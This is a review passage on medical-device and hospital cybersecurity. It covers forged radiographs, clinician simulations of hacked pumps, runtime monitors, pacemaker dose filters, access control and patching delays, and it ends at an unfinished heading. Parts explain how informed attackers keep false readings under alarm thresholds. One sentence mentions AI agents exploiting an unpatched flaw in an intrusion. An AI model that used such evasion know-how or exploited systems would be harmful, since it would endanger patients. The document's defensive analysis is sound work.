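An attacker might prefer editing a real image to inventing a whole one. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using image generators from OpenAI and Google. They made 640 diseased chest X-rays from text descriptions and another 640 by adding disease to a normal X-ray. Four radiologists judged these and 320 genuine X-rays one at a time. They recognised 56.1% of the fakes made from text and 34.0% of those made from a real X-ray,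 and called 7.6% of the genuine X-rays fake.

The radiologists did better when the researchers showed them a fake they had missed beside a genuine X-ray and asked which was fake, choosing correctly about 82% of the time. This test is much easier than spotting a fake in a hospital, where nobody tells a radiologist that one of two images is fake.

The problem extends to brain scans as well as X-rays. In the 2025 study *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, 16 radiologists rated real brain scans as only marginally more realistic than AI-generated ones.

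### Mock patients with hacked devices

A doctor at the bedside has an advantage over a radiologist because they can examine the patient as well as the device. Dameff, Selzer and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Cybersecurity Training Through Novel High-Fidelity Simulations*, tested whether this was enough for doctors to notice a compromised device. Three emergency physicians each treated one mock patient, represented first by an actor and later by a mannequin. In one case, an infusion pump had delivered several hours' worth of a heart drug in minutes. In the other two, an insulin pump had given an overdose and an implanted defibrillator kept shocking a patient who didn't need it.

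All three physicians eventually gave the right treatment, but none considered that someone might have compromised the device. The physician in the infusion pump case said they would have "grabbed the same pump for the next patient". Three physicians are too few to estimate how often doctors would notice an attack, but the experiment shows that a doctor can rescue one patient and still leave in use a device that could harm another.

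SC Media's *Doctors at RSA simulate emergency overdose caused by hacked medical pump* describes a similar demonstration at RSA, a security conference. The physician asked to replace the pump after learning that the drug bag was empty. The bag was good evidence of the overdose, independent of the pump, but she said she had not been looking at it.

Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, ran a larger test with 20 intensive care nurses in Germany. Each nurse looked after three patients, played by actors, whose monitors began to show dangerously low blood pressure one after another. The patients' behaviour gave no sign of this, and those who could speak normally said they felt well. Finally, the monitors showed low pressure for all six patients on the ward, three of whom existed only on the central screen. A colleague who knew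 about the attack gave hints.

For about four minutes, the false alarms affected only one, two or three patients, and no nurse rejected the readings. By the end, 12 of the 20 nurses had rejected them. Of the other eight, four stopped treatment in confusion or frustration, and four continued with treatment that would have harmed a real patient. All eight had received a strong hint that something was wrong with the monitors. Six of the 12 who rejected the readings didn't need such a hint.

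The nurses could have checked the readings by hand, but only five did. Four of them rejected the monitors, and the fifth found a mismatch but couldn't explain it and gave up. Ten nurses planned to call technical support, which the researchers considered the ideal response. One nurse wondered whether somebody was "messing with us".

The monitors in this test didn't use AI. A real attack could be harder to spot, because an attacker who targeted one patient would avoid the biggest clue in the test, the simultaneous alarms for all six patients. A patient under anaesthetic also couldn't tell anyone that they felt well.

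### Can training or warnings solve the problem?

Dameff argues in AAMC's *Exposing vulnerabilities* that doctors should learn to consider a disrupted device as a possible diagnosis. This seems sensible, since the physicians in his simulations hadn't known that a compromised device could harm a patient. But knowing this may not be enough to make doctors think of it in time.

Straw, Dobbin and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-based research for digital health pathologies*, ran simulations with 14 UK clinicians and medical students. Two of the four scenarios involved a faulty implant, though not a hacked one. Each session began with a lecture on illnesses caused by technology that mentioned hacked insulin pumps, but participants still said they would look for causes in the patient's body before suspecting the device. One said, "you just always presume the device is working well". Another recalled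 a real case in which staff took an hour to realise that a ventilator had broken.

After the sessions, participants rated their own knowledge and confidence significantly higher. The researchers didn't test whether participants would recognise a new case, so these ratings are weak evidence that the training worked.

Training people to spot altered images has had mixed results. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained networks to add signs of breast cancer to mammograms or remove them. The altered images caused an AI model to misclassify 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast radiologists judged 436 mammograms, half of them altered. They then studied 100 examples, each showing the original, the altered version and the difference between them, and judged 440 new images.

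| Reader's experience | Altered images recognised, before and after training | Genuine images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience became more accurate overall. The one with 13 years found more of the altered images, but also rejected about half of the genuine ones. The least experienced radiologist became much worse at finding altered images. Better teaching might achieve more, since the radiologists studied the examples alone and without explanation.

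Zhou and colleagues suggest that hospitals could tolerate more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. Whether they could depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one scan in 10,000 is a forgery, and radiologists perform as they did on the edited X-rays in the study by Wang and colleagues, recognising 34% of forgeries and wrongly flagging 7.6% of genuine scans. In 100,000 scans, they would catch three or four of the ten forgeries and flag about 7,600 genuine scans, which is more than 2,000 false alarms for each forgery caught. If each false alarm took ten minutes to investigate, they would take over 1,200 hours in total.

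In the study, 96% of the images that the radiologists flagged were fake, but only because fakes made up 80% of the set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a radiologist's suspicion would be much less reliable where fakes are rare. Radiologists in a hospital wouldn't be looking for fakes, so they would probably raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer fakes.

Attacks on single devices may well be rare. Dean Sittig, a professor of biomedical informatics, told AAMC that hackers have little incentive to target one pacemaker or pump unless it belongs to someone famous. But Straw and colleagues mention a reported domestic assault in the UK that used a Bluetooth-connected insulin pump. They don't say that the pump used AI. Someone with an abusive partner might be relying on that partner to notice when something is wrong.

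Training looks more promising if it teaches staff what to do when a device's readings don't match the patient's condition. They could take a measurement by hand, switch to a different model of device and call technical support. They wouldn't have to decide whether the cause was an attack, and the same steps would be useful if the device had an ordinary fault. The nurses who rejected the false readings tended to talk more with their patients and colleagues in the final phase of the study, which suggests that such conversations help, although the study was too small to prove it.

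Relying on someone to notice a problem does not help a patient who is asleep while an automated pump responds to false readings. The pump needs safeguards that work even if nobody notices.

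## How monitors and dose limits contain an attack

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a device's data or commands during use and raises an alarm or blocks a command if something looks wrong. It can act even if nobody notices the attack, so it can protect a sleeping patient. Some monitors check network traffic, while others check the readings that reach the model or the commands it sends.

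| Type | What it observes | What it can catch | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion detection | The size, rate and type of messages | Scans, floods of messages, unusual connections | Someone with a valid login who sends a harmful command |
| Check on incoming readings | Measurements, and how well they fit together | Sudden or inconsistent false values | Someone who changes readings slowly, or alters the command afterwards |
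| Limit on outgoing commands | The command, and often the patient's condition | An overdose, whatever caused it | Someone who stays within the limit, deceives it with false readings or rewrites it |

### Watching the network

Researchers usually train network monitors on recorded traffic. Two such datasets include no attack in which a valid account orders a dangerous dose. CICIoMT24, used in *A Tsetlin Machine-driven Intrusion Detection System for Next-Generation IoMT Security* (2026), covers 40 devices (25 real and 15 simulated), including baby monitors and chest heart-rate monitors. Its attacks include scans, impersonation and floods of messages that overwhelm a device. The other dataset, described in *On-Device Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-Based Intrusion Detection for Secure IoMT* (2026), covers an intrusion from the first network scan to copying data out of the network.

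Detectors score very highly on such datasets. *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026), a review, cites one with 99.9% accuracy and another that caught 99.98% of attacks with a precision of 96.98%, meaning that about 97 of every 100 alarms were correct. As with forged scans, most alarms on a real network would be false because attacks are rare. If a hospital's devices made a million connections a day and the first detector misjudged 0.1% of them, it would make about 1,000 mistakes a day, nearly all false alarms.

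A more accurate detector would still miss some attacks, because their traffic can look normal. Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026), in *Resilient Control Under Side-Channel Compromise for IoMT Devices*, describe the "verified attacker problem", in which a command signed with stolen credentials looks just like a clinician's. A network monitor might detect the theft, but it can't determine whether the dose is safe.

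### Checking readings as they arrive

*DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026) tests a neural network that looks for false readings in six signals at once, such as heart rate and blood pressure. It checks whether the signals agree with each other and whether each one changes naturally over time. The recordings came from intensive care patients and from 15 healthy people wearing sensors. The researchers simulated the attacks by inserting spikes, frozen values, slow drifts and constant offsets.

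For the smallest attacks, the network caught about 73% in the two intensive care datasets and 68% in the wearable data, and between 84% and 88% of its alarms were correct. It improved on the best existing detector, which caught 61% to 66%, but still missed more than a quarter of these attacks. Each attack changed one signal at a time, and the attacker knew nothing about the detector, so the test didn't cover attackers who falsify several signals and keep them consistent with each other.

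The design also has a filter that cancels an alarm if all the readings are physiologically possible and none has changed too fast. For systolic blood pressure, the permitted range is 50 to 260 mmHg, with a change of at most 7.5 per step. The filter reduces false alarms, but an attacker can exploit it by keeping false readings within these limits. If a patient's pressure were falling dangerously and the attacker kept the reported value near 120, the filter would cancel any alarm the network raised.

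Hasan and colleagues argue that an attacker on the network wouldn't know enough about the patient to do this. That seems optimistic, since someone who can intercept the readings can also read them. The paper reports that the filter barely reduced detection, and in one comparison the detection rate rose from 88.4% to 88.6% with the filter on. The rise must have another cause, because the filter only cancels alarms and can't catch extra attacks.

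### Checking insulin commands before delivery

Homa Alemzadeh's group at the University of Virginia has developed monitors that check insulin commands against the patient's current condition. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that follows 12 rules. Under one rule, the pump must not increase the dose if glucose is below target and falling and plenty of insulin from earlier doses is still active. The same increase might be correct after a large meal, so a single maximum dose can't replace the rule.

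The researchers adjusted the rules to each patient by simulating faults and attacks on the controller. In a comparison of three patients, rules based on other people's data missed 21% to 28% of hazards, while rules adjusted to the patient missed at most 2%.

The group's later system, *KnowSafe*, forecasts glucose and plans a series of corrective doses. The table compares the two.

| | 2021 monitor | *KnowSafe* |
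|---|---|---|
| Test data | 20 simulated patients | 20 simulated patients; real patient data for the glucose forecasts only |
| Hazards missed | About 1% of simulations or fewer | None with the short-range forecast |
| False alarms | 10–12% of simulations | 5.4% of harmless simulations |
| Warning before harm | About two hours on average | Forecasts 30 minutes and two hours ahead |
| Hazards prevented | 54% | 92.8% |
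| New hazards caused by false alarms | 8 | None |

The two studies define a hazard differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Still, the 2021 results show that detecting a hazard is much easier than preventing it. That monitor's fixed response was to stop insulin or give the maximum, and a pump can't take back insulin it has already delivered. *KnowSafe* acts earlier and more precisely. In its simulated attacks, the lowest glucose level was about 20 mg/dL without protection and 66 with it.

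These simulations covered about 12 hours overnight, with no meals or exercise. Real days are less predictable, so false alarms would probably be more common. The real patient data contained too few hazards to test more than the forecasts, which had typical errors of 6 to 8 mg/dL.

Both monitors also assume that nobody has tampered with the glucose readings or the monitor itself. *KnowSafe* partly tested the first assumption by adding the false-reading detector described earlier and estimating the true values from past data. The share of hazards prevented fell from 92.8% to 88.7%.

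To protect the monitor, the researchers suggest putting it inside the pump, close to the part that delivers insulin. This placement makes particular sense under an FDA framework that Mitra and colleagues describe for pumps, sensors and controllers that patients can combine across brands.

### Surgical robots leave less time

A surgical instrument can cut tissue at once, whereas insulin takes hours to act. In *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020) built a monitor that first identifies the surgeon's current task, then checks whether the robot's movement is safe for that task. They tested it on data from two surgical platforms.

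The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe events caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.88 for accidental or malicious faults and 0.76 for human errors. The average reaction window was 1.7 seconds for faults and 57 milliseconds for human errors. Nobody can respond in 57 milliseconds, so the robot would have to stop automatically.

Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, measured how small an error a monitor could detect. They added false values by computer to recordings from a real research robot and took 1 mm as the largest acceptable error at the instrument's tip.

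The monitor could detect an error of 0.14 mm when the robot's reported position jumped suddenly. When the error built up over about a quarter of a second, it had to reach 1.3 mm before the monitor detected it, which is already beyond the acceptable limit. The monitor did not detect much slower changes, such as ordinary cable stretch that made one joint's reported position wrong by 0.8 degrees over six hours. A separate hourly check against an external sensor could detect an unexplained drift of 0.65 mm.

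A check that compared the position the controller requested with the position the robot reported detected altered motor commands once the error reached 0.53 mm. A check that compared motor force with movement couldn't detect altered commands, but it was better at detecting false position reports. A robot therefore needs several checks, though each one can add false alarms.

### A filter that turns 300 beats a minute into 140

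Ohemeng and Sheldon simulated an attacker who uses valid credentials to command a pacemaker to pace the heart at 300 beats a minute. The simulated heart rate climbs towards 300 without a filter, but with one the device paces the heart at 140.

The filter uses a simple model of the heart:

rate of change of x = −α(x − 75) + β(u − 75)

Here x is the patient's heart rate and u is the pacing rate, both in beats per minute, and 75 is the resting heart rate. The constant α sets how quickly the heart returns to its resting rate, and β sets how strongly pacing changes the heart rate.

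The filter doesn't let x rise faster than γ(140 − x), where 140 is the maximum safe rate and γ sets how quickly the heart may approach it. The permitted rise shrinks as the heart rate gets closer to 140 and reaches zero there. Combining this rule with the model gives the constraint on the pacing command:

β(u − 75) ≤ α(x − 75) + γ(140 − x)

If a request breaks the constraint, the filter delivers the nearest pacing rate that satisfies it. The study sets α, β and γ to 0.8, so dividing both sides by 0.8 gives:

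u − 75 ≤ (x − 75) + (140 − x) = 65

This means u can be at most 140, whatever the patient's heart rate. The filter in this study is therefore a fixed ceiling, and one line of code that compares each command with 140 would do the same job and be easier to check.

If γ is 0.4 and the other constants stay at 0.8, the constraint simplifies to u ≤ 70 + 0.5x. The ceiling on u is then 107.5 when the heart rate is 75, 130 when it is 120, and 140 only when it is already 140.

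This makes the heart speed up more gradually. In the model, an attacker who always requests the highest permitted rate needs 1.7 seconds to raise the heart rate halfway from 75 to 140, compared with 0.9 seconds under the original settings. But the ceiling now depends on a measurement that the attacker may be able to falsify. If a patient's heart rate is 75 and the attacker makes it look like 120, the filter will allow 130 instead of 107.5. A false reading of 160 would raise the ceiling to 150. A safer design would use the lower of the two limits.

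### What the pacing study leaves out

The study ran the software in Google Colab, a cloud service for running code, rather than on a pacemaker. It used heart traces from four public recordings and a simulated response to pacing. Ohemeng and Sheldon report that each cycle takes 2.09 milliseconds, fast enough to process 360 measurements a second, and uses 7.2 millijoules. At that rate the software would draw about 2.6 watts, far too much for an implant whose battery must last for years. The simple comparison with 140 would need very little power.

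The filter would also allow many harmful commands. An attacker could request 139 beats a minute and maintain that rate all night, which could be dangerous for a patient with heart disease. A limit on how long the device may pace at a high rate would help, but the study doesn't include one. The right maximum rate also differs between patients and between rest and exercise.

Withholding pacing may be worse. The constraint has no lower limit, so the filter would accept a request for 30 beats a minute, and in the study's model the heart rate would then settle at 30. Too little pacing can be fatal for patients who depend on their pacemaker for nearly every heartbeat, so the device needs a minimum as well as a maximum.

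Finally, the study assumes that the attacker can send commands but can't change the filter. Someone with root access could raise the limit from 140 to 300, just as they could change an alert threshold, unless separate hardware protected it. The constraint also ignores the random variation in the paper's heart model. For both reasons, the paper's claim that the filter makes harm from pacing commands "mathematically impossible" is too strong.

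### Three false alarms a day

A glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them raises about three false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year for each patient. If one patient in a thousand were attacked each year, there would be about a million false alarms for each attack.

To limit false alarms to one a month, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one reading in 8,600. Alternatively, it could wait for two suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm. If the mistakes were independent, this would cut false alarms from three a day to about one every five weeks, but it would delay alarms by five minutes. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because mistakes tend to cluster, as when a meal or a badly placed sensor affects several readings in a row.

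The problem is much worse for a surgical robot. Zhang and colleagues' monitor makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so a 1% error rate would mean about 158 false alarms an hour. Its ability to recognise small errors was tested by checking whether it usually scored altered data higher than clean data, which doesn't require an alarm threshold. When the researchers limited false alarms, they found no workable setting for detecting sudden jumps, gradual changes or random noise.

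A false-alarm percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. The 2021 insulin monitor wrongly flagged at most about 1% of individual readings, but 10% to 12% of whole simulations. *KnowSafe*'s 5.4% is a share of 12.5-hour simulations, which corresponds to about one false alarm every ten days. False alarms per patient per day would be more useful to patients and hospitals.

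*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists alarm fatigue (the habit of ignoring frequent alarms) among the risks of automated insulin delivery. An attacker can also cause it deliberately, and Hasan and colleagues describe one who triggers false alerts until staff stop trusting the monitor. A test should therefore include attempts to set off alarms as well as attempts to avoid them.

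A monitor that changes treatment automatically works without anyone having to pay attention, but its false alarms can injure patients directly. A rival method tested alongside *KnowSafe* intervened unnecessarily in 96.9% of harmless simulations and created a new hazard in 21.3% of them.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the monitor

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker falsify readings by a larger amount. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a patient's glucose reading differs from an independent forecast by more than 30 mg/dL. An attacker can add 29 to every reading without triggering the alarm. Under the simple dosing rule used earlier, a patient with a target of 110 would end up at 81, which is safe. If the designer raises the threshold to 50, the attacker can add 49 and bring the patient down to 61, which is hypoglycaemia.

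A monitor with a memory, like *KnowSafe*'s detector for false readings, can contain the attack better. Suppose such a monitor ignores the first 10 mg/dL of each difference between the reading and the forecast, adds up the rest and raises an alarm when the total passes 60. An attacker who adds 29 to each reading adds 19 to the total each time, so the fourth reading triggers the alarm. To stay hidden indefinitely, they can add no more than 10, which leaves the patient's glucose at 100. This works only if the attacker can't influence the forecast, because a forecast based on recent readings may gradually drift towards the false values.

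In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues compared a monitor that had a memory with one that didn't on a working water treatment system (*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*). They made an acid pump keep running while it reported that it was off. With both monitors set to the same false alarm rate, only the one with a memory detected the attack. An insulin pump could misreport its deliveries in the same way.

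They also proposed comparing monitors by how much damage an attacker can do without triggering an alarm, at a given rate of false alarms. For an insulin monitor, researchers could set the alarm threshold according to how many false alarms a patient will tolerate, then give the attacker full knowledge of the monitor and report the lowest glucose the attacker could cause undetected. A detection rate can't provide this, because it depends on which attacks the researchers chose and counts a missed harmless change the same as a missed fatal dose.

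*KnowSafe* comes closest to this kind of test. Its attacker knew how the system worked and paused whenever the next step would have triggered an alarm. Glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL in every simulation. Against two other methods, the same attacker caused hazards in 45% and 77% of cases. The result is encouraging, but the attacker used a fixed list of attacks and didn't search for the most harmful doses that would go undetected.

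The surgical robot's hourly check did badly against an informed attacker. The check detects mismatches between two measurements that normally change together when a cable stretches. An attacker who changes both in the right proportion can hide every error the researchers tested, up to 0.8 degrees. The attacker needs to know that proportion only to within about 10%, and Zhang and colleagues note that anyone could estimate it from a public dataset.

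## How access control, network separation and updates hold up

Monitors and dose limits matter most once an attacker is inside. Access control, network separation and software updates are meant to keep attackers out or restrict what they can reach. Inspectors have checked these defences at hospitals and testers have attacked a few, but much of the advice on them is expert opinion.

### What each defence denies an attacker

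Authentication checks who is connecting to a device, and least privilege limits what each user or program may do there. Software signing lets the device reject programs that the device's manufacturer didn't approve. Network separation blocks connections from machines that don't need to contact the device.

| Defence | What it denies an attacker | Who can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Control of a device just because they can reach it | Someone with a stolen login, or a way around the login check |
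| Least privilege | Anything beyond the job of the account or program they have taken over | Someone whose aim falls within that job, or who finds a second flaw |
| Signed software | The ability to install an altered program, even with a valid login | Someone with the signing key, or with root access to a program already running |
| Network separation | A connection to the device from most other machines | Someone at the bedside, or on a machine that is allowed to connect |

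*Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* (Laskov, 2026) reports that a Biotronik pacemaker had no authentication for changes to its settings or built-in software. Researchers also demonstrated some attacks from close range. Requiring a login would stop a stranger with the right equipment, but it might also lock out an emergency doctor who has never treated the patient. Signed updates don't have this drawback, because nobody needs to replace a pacemaker's software in an emergency, so a manufacturer can be much stricter about updates than about treatment settings.

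The login check can also be faulty. Vendors and hospital IT staff use BeyondTrust's software to administer medical devices remotely. Health-ISAC's *BeyondTrust Patches Critical Authentication Bypass Flaws in Remote Access Software* (2026), a bulletin from the health sector's threat-sharing group, warned in July that attackers could bypass the software's login. BeyondTrust updated its cloud customers automatically, but nearly 2,000 copies that customers run themselves were still exposed online. Network barriers are usually set to let this kind of remote access through, so an attacker who takes it over may reach devices that an ordinary office computer can't.

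Least privilege tends to fail in a less dramatic way, with staff having access they don't need. At a veterans' hospital in Spokane, volunteers and scheduling clerks could open a screen of unredacted personal data, according to *Inspection of Information Security at the VA Spokane Healthcare System in Washington* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Anyone who stole a clerk's password could have seen the same screen.

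### When a login delays treatment

Strict access control can harm patients too, if a doctor can't get a result or adjust a device in time. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven says in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026) that hospitals relax some controls for this reason. Ward workstations, for example, stay logged in for a whole shift. A visitor who sits down at one has the privileges of the nurse who logged in, and the logs will record the visitor's actions under that nurse's name.

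Hospitals also use "break-glass" access, which Preuveneers sums up as "allow first, audit afterwards". In an emergency, a clinician can immediately open a record they don't normally have permission to see, and someone later checks whether they had a good reason.

Auditing access afterwards works best when the main danger is snooping, because staff know they may be caught. It works poorly for commands, because an audit the next morning can't undo an insulin overdose, and the threat of blame won't deter an attacker using a stolen account. A safer design for an AI-controlled pump would let any clinician stop it or switch it to manual control in an emergency, but not raise its maximum dose or replace its model.

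The audit also needs complete logs and someone to read them. VA inspectors found logs missing for half of the databases at the Tuscaloosa medical centre, according to HIPAA Journal. If 2,000 clinicians each used emergency access once a month and each use took five minutes to check, the checks would take 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time job.

Evangelos Markatos, a professor at the University of Crete, told Zorz in *Slow security in a hospital doesn't stop attackers, it stops doctors* (2026) that staff may bypass a control that slows urgent work, and that bypassing it creates a far greater risk than the control prevents. He recommends faster authentication and single sign-on, which lets people log in once for several systems. He thinks hospitals should redesign any control that fails under emergency pressure. Preuveneers similarly argues that controls must fit the way people work. Both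 views are expert opinions and don't measure how often staff bypass controls or how much harm follows.

### Networks that are separate only on paper

Hospitals usually separate devices by dividing the network into segments. An access control list sets which machines may connect to each segment. An ultrasound workstation, for example, might need to contact only the image archive and the server that schedules scans. If the list allows only those connections, an attacker on a clerk's computer can't connect to the workstation, but one who takes over the archive still can.

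Network segments without access control lists don't keep anyone out. At Tuscaloosa, 19 segments containing 221 medical and special-purpose devices had no such lists, so any user could reach the devices. SC Magazine reports the same problem at a VA centre in Southern Oregon, where it affected 26 medical computers or devices in eight segments.

VA OIG's *Inspection of Information Security at the VA Saginaw Healthcare System in Michigan* (2026) also found medical devices without this protection. It also reports that staff did not always verify vendors' identities before giving them access, and had poor control over some highly privileged accounts. By February 2026, about ten months after the inspectors' visit, the hospital had shown that it had dealt with all three problems.

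Findings from these sites can't show how common the omission is across all hospitals, because the inspector general typically picks sites that the VA's annual audit hasn't covered or that did badly before. But the same omission at several of them suggests that it is an easy mistake to make and overlook.

One reason may be disagreement about which machines need protection. In Southern Oregon, the VA replied that the devices did not meet its definition of devices that need isolation. VA OIG's *Inspection of Information Security at the Southern Oregon Rehabilitation Center and Clinics* reports that the facility itself had listed them as containing medical systems. AI software that runs on an ordinary PC could easily be missed in the same way, because the PC doesn't look like a medical device.

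Hospitals also can't separate devices they don't know about. An older audit of the VA hospital in Alexandria found 872 devices that the VA had not accounted for (Becker's Hospital Review, *Watchdog finds outdated cybersecurity, IT systems at VA hospital*). The security vendor Claroty found game consoles, streaming sticks and Teslas on hospital and industrial networks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation*).

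The equipment that runs the network can be out of date as well. At the VA's Bedford hospital, about 87% of network devices used operating systems that did not meet the security baseline, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Audit Highlights System Life-Cycle Management Issues* (2024). This figure does not cover medical devices, but flaws in network equipment can weaken network separation if hospitals rely on that equipment to block connections.

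Microsegmentation is a stricter approach that sets rules for small groups of machines or even single ones. In Zorz's *Yes, but securely* (2026), Rocco Saviano of Italy's Istituto Nazionale Tumori, a cancer institute, explains how it can keep care running after an attacker gets inside, though his explanation is a practitioner's account rather than a test.

### What simulated attacks found

The US health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, has tested several hospitals by attacking them. The results are fairly encouraging.

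| Hospital | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Large, northeastern | Weaknesses in two of 26 systems reachable from the internet; no employee fell for a phishing email |
| Large, southeastern | Defences detected most attacks on four web applications, but testers captured login details and got into one |
| Small, southeastern | Defences worked against the simulated attacks, and the hospital flagged the testing as suspicious |

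HHS OIG's *A Large Southeastern Hospital Could Improve Certain Security Controls* (2026) covers a test of the hospital's defences. HIPAA Journal reports that the testers used captured login details to open an application for managing accounts, and that another weakness let them manipulate an application. According to Health Exec's *OIG audit of hospital’s cybersecurity finds vulnerabilities in common web applications*, the inspectors recommended multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough. HHS OIG's *A Small Southeastern Hospital Had Effective Cybersecurity Controls* made no recommendations.

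The testers attacked internet-facing systems at the two large hospitals. Their results give some evidence of how hard it is to get in, but little about whether an intruder could then reach an infusion pump or a computer that runs a diagnostic model. To measure that, a hospital could give testers control of one office computer and count the medical devices they reach.

Intuitive Surgical said a separate network kept its surgical robots working during the 2026 break-in. But this is the company's own account, and the attacker may never have tried to reach the robots.

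### How many devices have known flaws

The two most quoted figures are too old to be a good guide to what hospitals use now. The FBI's estimate that 53% of connected devices had critical vulnerabilities dates from 2022, and the survey of 966 medical devices dates from 2023.

Newer evidence is less precise. RunSafe, a security vendor, surveyed more than 550 healthcare decision-makers in the US, UK and Germany. *Healthcare faces growing AI medical device security risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding AI-enabled devices to environments that already contain unsupported or unpatchable equipment. The survey measures what respondents believe about their devices, which may differ from what a scan would find.

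Inspectors count actual flaws, but only at one site at a time. At the VA's Battle Creek hospital, VA OIG found 25 vulnerabilities on seven medical devices that were missing from the reports staff used to manage repairs, so staff could have fixed every reported flaw and still left these devices exposed.

### Why fixes arrive late

Hospitals often can't install a fix as soon as it comes out. IoT For All's *Mitigating IoT Medical Device Risks (Part III)* explains that when Microsoft releases a Windows security patch, the manufacturer of a Windows-based medical device has to check that the patch won't affect how the device works. For an AI-enabled device, that check should include running the model on test cases before and after the patch to see whether any answers change.

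The hospital then has to take the device out of use. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Healthcare Lifelines with Medical IoT Security* notes that patching at once can delay treatment, while waiting leaves the device exposed. The company sells a product meant to avoid this choice, but hospitals do face it. One with a single MRI scanner can't update it without cancelling or moving appointments.

Both steps are harder with older devices. Hospitals keep some equipment for 15 or 20 years, often longer than the manufacturer of its operating system provides support. Markatos notes that updating a 15-year-old device can disrupt care or void the device's safety certification.

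Official deadlines reflect these difficulties. In April 2024 the VA extended its deadline for fixing critical vulnerabilities from 30 days to 60, according to VA OIG's *Inspection of Information Security at the Battle Creek Healthcare System in Michigan* (2025). Hospitals can miss even generous deadlines. Some flaws at Alexandria were still on the network three years after the VA first found them.

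Releasing an update isn't always enough. Orthanc is an open-source server that stores medical images, so an attacker who controls one could alter a scan before an AI model analyses it. Before version 1.5.8, turning on remote access did not automatically require users to log in. The developers fixed this in October 2019 but didn't request a CVE number, so many users may not have known about the flaw.

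SecurityWeek's *Orthanc Server Vulnerability Poses Risk to Medical Data, Healthcare Operations* reports that a researcher found 615 Orthanc servers exposed to the internet more than five years later. An Orthanc developer warned that even regularly updated servers could be open if their owners had kept an old settings file. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

### AI finds flaws faster than hospitals can fix them

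In October 2026 Google said that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. Earlier leading models had missed the flaw, which exposed sensitive personal information. Zorz (2026) notes in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed it. The announcement concerns a privacy flaw, so it isn't evidence that an attacker could change a diagnosis or a dose.

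A November study is more relevant to medical devices because it examined embedded software, which is built into equipment. The security vendor Forescout used AI to search ten TCP/IP stacks, the programs that let a device communicate over a network. The team found 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours, according to Geller (2026) in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*. The company estimates that this would have taken nine months without AI.

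That estimate is Forescout's own, but an earlier project makes it believable. Project Memoria took 18 months to find nearly 100 flaws in 15 TCP/IP stacks, according to SecurityWeek. Many of the fixes never reached the devices. Some developers repaired flaws without publishing a CVE number, so companies using the software in their products didn't know they needed to update. Faster discovery doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse if developers quietly fix more flaws.

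A few days after the Forescout report, hospitals had to respond to "Java4Shell", an AI-found flaw in the Java programming platform that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. CISA warned about the flaw on 17 November. *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA told organisations to look for copies of Java bundled inside other companies' applications as well. A hospital may not know that a device contains Java, and may need the manufacturer to update it.

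Hospital teams responded to a Java flaw by checking their networks and medical devices, trying to "patch before they hack", in the words of the American Hospital Association's John Riggi. On 18 November the association knew of no harm to hospital operations beyond the work of responding, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reports in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* that attackers were trying to exploit the flaw by the next day, but nobody had confirmed a successful attack.

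One emergency patch is manageable, but frequent ones are harder to handle. Java's runtime received four updates in 29 days, according to *What Java4Shell Teaches About Patching Java at AI Speed* (2026), an article from the Java vendor Azul. The VA allows 60 days, more than twice as long, for fixing a single critical flaw. A manufacturer that takes a month to validate each update would still be testing the first when the fourth came out.

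Attackers can exploit a flaw before validation is complete. They began attacking OpenEMR, a health record system used by around 100,000 medical providers, a day after the security company VulnCheck disclosed a set of flaws. Monitum OT's *Attackers exploit OpenEMR medical record flaws a day after disclosure* (2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. VulnCheck logged these on its own test systems, so the number measures attackers' interest, not how many clinics they breached. In the MONAI Label intrusion, the AI agents exploited a flaw before any fix existed.

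AI can help defenders too. Google says Argon can find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities without human help, which should shorten the first stage of a repair. It helps less with the later stages, because manufacturers still have to test the patch on their devices and hospitals still have to schedule its installation.

### Protecting a device that nobody can patch

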